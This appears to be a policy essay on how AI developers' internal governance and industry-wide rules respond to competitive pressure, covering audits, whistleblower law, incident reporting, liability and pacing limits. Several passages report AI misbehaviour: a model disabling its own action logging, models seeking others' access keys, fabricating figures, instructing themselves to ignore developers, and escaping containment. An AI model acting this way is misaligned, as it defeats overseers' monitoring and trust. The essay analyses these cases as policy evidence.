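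A court would probably treat dangerous models as a central risk for an AI developer. But directors who make an honest effort and fail are not liable, and Delaware courts are much more willing to find a breach of duty when directors ignore illegal conduct than when they take a bad business risk. State safety laws could therefore strengthen the duty. Once California can fine a developer for violating its own published framework, a board that ignores such violations is ignoring illegal conduct.

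The duty of oversight mostly requires a company to collect information and respond to it, which takes little time. It doesn't require a company to move more slowly than its rivals, so companies can meet it even under strong competition, but it can't do much to restrain that competition.

Public benefit corporation law gives directors more freedom to be cautious. Because they must balance profit against other interests, they can defend a costly delay if they considered the decision properly. They could usually defend a hasty release in the same way. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. After Anthropic's listing, many investors could meet that test, but the people most worried about safety may own no shares. OpenAI's duty to consider only its mission is stricter,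 and the attorneys general can press the company to honour it.

### Protection for staff who speak up

An internal reporting channel lets staff raise a concern even when their manager blocks it. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) found that companies whose staff used such channels more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a large number of reports can be a good sign. If a developer has no reports, its staff may be afraid to make them.

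California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone suitable inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

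The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a problem would have to rely on more general laws. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

A company's own written policies partly determine what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework that mostly covers models released to customers. If that is right, an employee who reports that OpenAI broke one of the stronger promises in the Preparedness Framework may not be reporting a violation of the law.

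European Union law protects a wider group, including contractors and job applicants, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months. If it punishes someone who reported a breach, it must prove it had another reason. These rules may offer little help to a researcher in San Francisco, who would need a European court to enforce them against an American employer.

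The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or serious dangers to public safety. Companies could not make them sign away those rights. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

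Competition does little to weaken these protections, because listening to staff does not delay a model. But competition does give companies a real reason to protect trade secrets, and they can describe a safety disclosure as a leak. Staff and companies both benefit from clear rules, written before a dispute, about whom staff may tell about safety concerns.

### Pay tied to safety

In the earlier example, removing the reward for speed works much better than threatening to take it back. The manager stood to gain a $1 million bonus by releasing on time, against an average loss of $0.5 million from a 5% chance of an accident. If the company takes the bonus back after an accident, the manager still keeps it 95% of the time, so the average net gain from releasing on time falls only from $0.5 million to $0.45 million. If the company instead pays the same bonus for thorough testing, whatever the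 release date, the manager gains nothing by releasing on time and still faces the average loss of $0.5 million.

Rewarding good safety figures can backfire. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, told shareholders that 2010, the year the rig exploded, had been its best year for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its formula relied on overall incident rates. The executives later gave the money to the victims' families. An AI developer that paid bonuses for a low number of reported incidents would give its staff a reason not to report them.

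Bonuses also matter little to founders with billions of dollars in shares. Pay reform is most useful for the managers who set test schedules and decide whether a problem is serious enough to report upward. A company can change these managers' bonuses without falling behind its rivals, although engineers with scarce skills may still prefer a rival that offers more equity.

### What outsiders can check

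Christiano writes that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Most internal remedies are difficult to judge that way.

| Measure | What outsiders can check | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Who has it, and the published rules | Who asked for a halt, and who overruled them |
| Internal audit | Whether it exists and whom it reports to | Its findings, and whether managers acted on them |
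| Board safety committee | Its members, their other jobs and its formal powers | What it knew, when, and how much staff help it had |
| Staff channels | Written policies, lawsuits, and yearly totals that California's attorney general must publish from 2027 | How many reports staff made internally, and what happened to those who made them |
| Pay | Top executives' pay at listed companies | Bonuses for the managers who run tests and launches |

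A company could publish more without revealing anything useful to a rival. OpenAI could report each year how many delays its committee requested and how long they lasted, and Anthropic could do the same for reports of noncompliance.

### One warning in two companies

Twelve days before a release, a tester might find that in 3 of 200 test runs the model switched off the software recording its actions.

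At a company without these measures, the tester reports the problem to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. The manager's summary mentions a logging fault in 1.5% of runs. An executive asks whether it is a reason to delay, nobody says yes, and the company releases the model on time. The tester cannot reach the board and has signed an agreement never to criticise the company, so the directors don't learn about the problem until a customer does.

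At a company with these remedies, the safety officer opens a case, and the release can't go ahead until someone closes it in writing. After two days of work, engineers learn that the model had found a password left within its reach. They remove the password and add a second record that the model cannot alter. They still don't know whether the model was trying to hide something, and a proper study would take six weeks. The officer wants to wait for the study, but the chief executive expects a rival to launch the following week and doesn't want to wait.

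Both put their case to the board's safety committee, which also has an internal audit showing that a third of tests run without monitoring. The committee orders monitoring for all tests, allows a limited release to customers who agree to close supervision, and tells the company to finish the study before releasing the model more widely.

Someone who blames competition would say that a rival's launch date still led the second company to release a model that might be deceiving it. Better information might not have changed that. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and take it anyway. If the committee had insisted on waiting six weeks every time, the company might eventually have lost its place at the frontier to one that never waited.

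The objection is right about the six-week study. In Gan's model, a company racing two others would accept a six-week delay only if it removed at least about 11% of the danger. But the company would accept the two-day repair if it removed just over 0.5%. The badly governed company skipped that repair too, although it faced the same rival. How much good governance can achieve in a race therefore depends on how much of the danger quick precautions would remove, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

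A company that knowingly takes a risk can also prepare in case its decision is wrong. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the fuel tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because waiting would have left less time to finish the space station, and he explained his decision in public. The crew could inspect the heat shield in orbit and shelter on the station if they found damage. NASA had arranged neither for Columbia. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right.

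Written objections can become a routine that protects executives more than the public, particularly if the company overrules every one. But they also leave a record that could help show whether competition or poor governance was to blame for a decision. Competition was probably the cause if a committee wrote that it would have waited six weeks had its rivals done the same, while a warning that never reached the committee is a failure of the company's own governance.

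## Rules and agreements that bind all developers

A company that would wait six weeks if its rivals waited too cannot make them wait by reforming itself. It needs a rule or agreement that also covers them. Such rules and agreements can reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, reduce the reward for being first, give companies better reasons to trust one another, or change what they know about each other's progress.

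### Minimum standards and licences

A binding minimum standard makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because every rival has to take the same precaution. It can also lead developers to be safer than it requires. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If the law forbids anyone to go below 0.7, the rival can't overtake by cutting corners beyond that point, so the leader can use its advantage to be more cautious and choose almost 0.9. The probability of disaster falls from 80% to little more than 10%. This result assumes a regulator that can measure safety as exactly as the model specifies it, and AI has no such regulator.

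A licence is stricter, because a company must satisfy the regulator before it sells anything. In June 2026, Amodei proposed something close to this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. But a licence tied to release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

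### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's rules come closest to a standard that binds all developers. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe have the same duties as European ones.

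The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. It also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far that exemption covers dangerous tests.

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a frontier developer. A company with revenue of $5 billion a month takes in that much about every nine minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours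 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
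| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Relies on evaluation and the power to block | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Depends on tests that can detect the danger |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, adds liability, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

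Of the three acts, the MONITOR Act would do most to equalise the burden of caution at release across developers. The SAFE AI Act would cover more of a company's internal work and is the only one that would let the government directly limit the speed of development.

### Third-party audits

Audits help mainly by giving companies grounds to trust that their rivals are careful. In a stag hunt, a company that is confident of this does better by being careful too, but it has little reason to believe its rivals' own assurances.

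The confidence an audit can justify depends on what the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Findings can become misleading within days or weeks as models change, so each report should state the conditions that would invalidate it.

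One answer to that problem is to give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. By November, according to Amodei, embedded evaluators had started work. Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that competition is a weak excuse for refusing such access.

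Amodei cites a precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But such access doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

An auditor that depends on a company for income may not report problems it finds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is careful. If the rival's auditor passes 95% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, a clean report raises that estimate to 88%. If the auditor still passes 95% of careful companies but also passes 70% of careless ones to keep them as clients, a clean report raises the estimate only to 67%.

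*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In this group, false reports of compliance fell by 80% and the plants reduced their pollution.

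AI auditors' work would be harder to recheck than pollution auditors' work, because inspectors can't measure a model's intentions the way they measure a chimney's emissions. Few organisations have the skills to audit AI developers, so a regulator would have few auditors to assign. But paying auditors independently of the companies they audit and randomly rechecking their work would help with simpler questions, such as whether a company monitors every test. Brundage and colleagues also want limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accountants.

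The companies' attitude to compulsory audits is evidence about the two causes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat audit mandates in states including Massachusetts. The opposition he alleges fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI would gladly accept scrutiny if its rivals had to accept it too, though OpenAI may have disliked the details or preferred a single federal rule.

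### Incident reports

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models misbehaved, the earliest from October 2025. One model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Another wrote itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the reporting system that OpenAI introduced alongside the disclosures. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but the pressure to withhold it might come from those same leaders.

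A company that reports its mistakes looks worse than rivals that stay silent. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage and lets developers learn from each other's mistakes. A legal deadline for reporting also helps with internal governance, because it forces someone to tell senior management what happened.

The existing duties to report incidents have large gaps. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. The EU's duty depends on how regulators interpret one definition, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office that its agent breached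 an Australian government health portal in June.

Near misses matter most to other developers, but a definition based on harm can easily leave them out. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it, even if no one is hurt. Aviation's experience suggests that the rule should also protect people from punishment when they report honest mistakes.

Good reports could also help determine which cause was responsible. Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Many outside security experts thought basic controls could have prevented such incidents.

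### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability reduces what a company gains by cutting corners. In the earlier invented example of a prisoner's dilemma, a company that cut corners got 4 if its rival was careful and 1 if its rival was careless, while a careful company got 3 and 0. If a company that cuts corners also expects to pay damages of 2, its payoffs fall to 2 and −1. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies don't need to trust each other.

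Lawsuits can only give a developer enough reason to prevent harm if victims can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can pay for it. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save society an average of $1 billion a year. A developer with $200 billion to lose would save an average of only $200 million a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

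Compulsory insurance could close that gap if the cover were large enough, since the premium would reflect the whole risk. But the insurance scheme for the entire American nuclear industry provides only about $16 billion. A policy of that size would give a developer with $200 billion at stake no extra reason for caution, though it might give a small startup one.

For the largest developers, the better argument for insurance is that an insurer assesses the risk independently. Trout points out that insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for poor practice, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. This could correct the overconfidence of executives who underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. But insurance can also make a company more careless, since somebody else pays for part of the damage, and insurers may underprice risk to win customers, which would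 continue the race to the bottom among insurers.

Trout therefore proposes an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which stands to gain from such a mandate, though the company did not fund the research.

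The law on liability is still developing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In Europe, a new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. However, it compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim compensation under it.

### When an industry polices itself

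A peer inspection body shows each company how careful the others are, which affects how much they trust one another. The nuclear industry's inspection body could also turn to a regulator and an insurer when embarrassing a company didn't work. The chemical industry tried something similar without the backing of a regulator or an insurer.

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, accident prevention and relations with neighbours. The association required its members to join the programme, but in the programme's early years it did not require independent checks and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

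*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that, without explicit sanctions, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little of the work. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison can't show exactly what members would have done otherwise, but it doesn't support the idea that the codes reduced pollution.

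Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimate that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. One plausible reason it worked better for accidents than for emissions is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own staff, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. If that is right, voluntary cooperation between AI developers should work better against the theft of model weights, which hurts the developer, than against attacks that hurt other people.

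The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026, looks more like Responsible Care than the nuclear institute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Judging by the chemical industry's record, that decision matters more than the wording of the commitments.

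### Limits on the pace of AI development

Pacing reduces the pressure to race most directly, because companies have less to gain by hurrying when they all face the same limit. In Gan's model, companies under a common pace accept a month's delay for a much smaller gain in safety than racing companies require.

Support for the idea grew quickly in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading developers published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

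Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count comparing the open letter's signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, while SpaceX was notably absent. The signatures show that many senior people believe competition constrains them, though most staff did not sign.

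Critics of the petition replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. The AI Daily Brief thought this objection had merit. Anthropic had already responded to it in June, arguing that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation that is needed, as reported by Quartz (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei proposes two steps to follow embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the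 risk. His November essay adds a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors.

On November 30, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may go beyond human ability, and want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each limit. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His scepticism is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are adequate. The developers' safety frameworks already contain thresholds of that kind, and several companies have weakened their pledges to pause at them.

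A limit also needs a metric, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests pretraining loss. This loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own figures in November, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity in those figures fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a limit restored the earlier rate, one year of progress at the current rate would take about seven years.

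Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

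A limit on loss alone would shift competition to reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also develop better training methods while they waited for the limit to rise, then advance quickly once it did. Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on a single measure, but weaker against one that combines loss, tests of finished models, and the amount of research AI does by itself.

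A limit also lets rivals catch up while the leader waits. In Armstrong's model, with enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2 when its lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. If a government lifted the limit on a fixed date and left nothing in its place, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the race before the limit. The government would have to keep minimum standards in force afterward.

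### What rivals should know about each other

If companies publish how they keep their models safe, a developer that learns its rivals are careful has less reason to cut corners. Publishing what their models can do can have the opposite effect, because a developer that learns its rivals are just ahead may cut more corners, as happens in Armstrong's model when teams discover one another's capabilities.

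*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify sharing them. But every rival could also see from the figures that OpenAI's progress had sped up sevenfold, and news like that could make a company shorten its tests.

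Secrecy can undermine limits on capabilities. Nobody can enforce a limit without measuring capabilities, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that can hide their progress find it harder to sustain restraint. Kolt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers would give details of training and capabilities only to the government, but share information about risks and safeguards with one another. Only developers that contributed would receive this shared information, so none could benefit from its rivals' reports while keeping its own mistakes secret.

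Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. Embedded evaluators could handle some of these cases by confirming that a company had stayed below a limit without telling its rivals how far below.

Publishing safeguards can also backfire if it reveals that a rival is careless. Under its competitor clause, OpenAI could treat that as a reason to weaken its own precautions. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a minimum standard, so that a company can report a careless rival to a regulator instead of lowering its own precautions to match.

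### Competition law, foreign rivals and incumbents

An agreement between companies to slow AI development may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrict output together, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

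Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals on safety, because companies that may discuss how careful to be can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the rules required.

Companies can still lobby together, as the petition's signatories did, and obey limits that a government sets. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Pachocki's proposal may partly avoid this problem because each company would adopt the limits individually, but a court could still infer an agreement from matching promises. A statute that set the limits or expressly allowed the talks would carry less legal risk.

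Foreign developers are harder to bind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't, according to Axios. His argument is strongest against a complete stop. If, to use invented numbers, American developers were eight months ahead and slowed down by a quarter while Chinese developers advanced at the old American speed, the lead would last 32 months. That would leave time to negotiate, though stolen model weights or a Chinese breakthrough could end the lead much sooner.

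The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement. A government's rules on sales reach further than its rules on training. Europe, for example, can restrict a Chinese model in its own market but can't stop anyone in China from building a stronger one. Limiting what is built there would take an agreement between governments. The United States and China set up an incident hotline in September, but they are still far from a limit that either could verify.

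The last objection is that today's leaders will write rules that protect them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A limit on how fast each company may improve would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, whereas a limit on how capable any model may be would hold back the leader first and let others catch up, so a leader's support for it is harder to explain as self-interest.

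Paperwork is a familiar barrier to small competitors, since an audit may cost a startup nearly as much as it costs Google. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but this exempts a small company with a dangerous model from those duties.

Karpf's objection is mainly about who decides, which is a reason to prefer a public regulator to an industry body. But companies can capture a public body too, as they did Japan's nuclear regulator. Capture is harder when one agency licenses models, a separate one investigates accidents, and companies can't choose their auditors.

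### Which remedy fits which cause

Some of these remedies address both causes, but usually one more than the other. In the table, "governance" means a company's control over its own decisions.

| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop authority | Governance: safety staff lack power | Long delays still help rivals |
| Internal audit | Governance: warnings do not reach the board | Managers may ignore the findings |
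| Board safety committee | Governance: nobody checks the chief executive | It may lack information, and a controlling owner can replace its members |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Governance: staff fear reporting problems | Someone must still act on the report |
| Pay tied to safety | Governance: managers gain from speed | Bonuses matter little to founders |
| Minimum standards and licensing | Competition: rivals can skip precautions | Regulators may lack good tests, and release rules miss internal use |
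| Third-party audits | Both: rivals distrust each other, and boards rely on management | Auditors may depend on their clients and cannot force changes |
| Incident reporting | Governance, and the disadvantage of reporting alone | Narrow definitions leave out near misses |
| Liability | Competition: cutting corners pays | A company cannot pay for the largest disasters |
| Compulsory insurance | Both: companies bear too little of the risk, and executives underestimate it | Cover is small, and insurers may underprice risk |
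| Peer inspection body | Governance, and distrust between rivals | Companies can ignore it if it has no sanctions |
| Pacing limits | Competition: the prize for speed | Measures are easy to game, and foreign developers may not take part |
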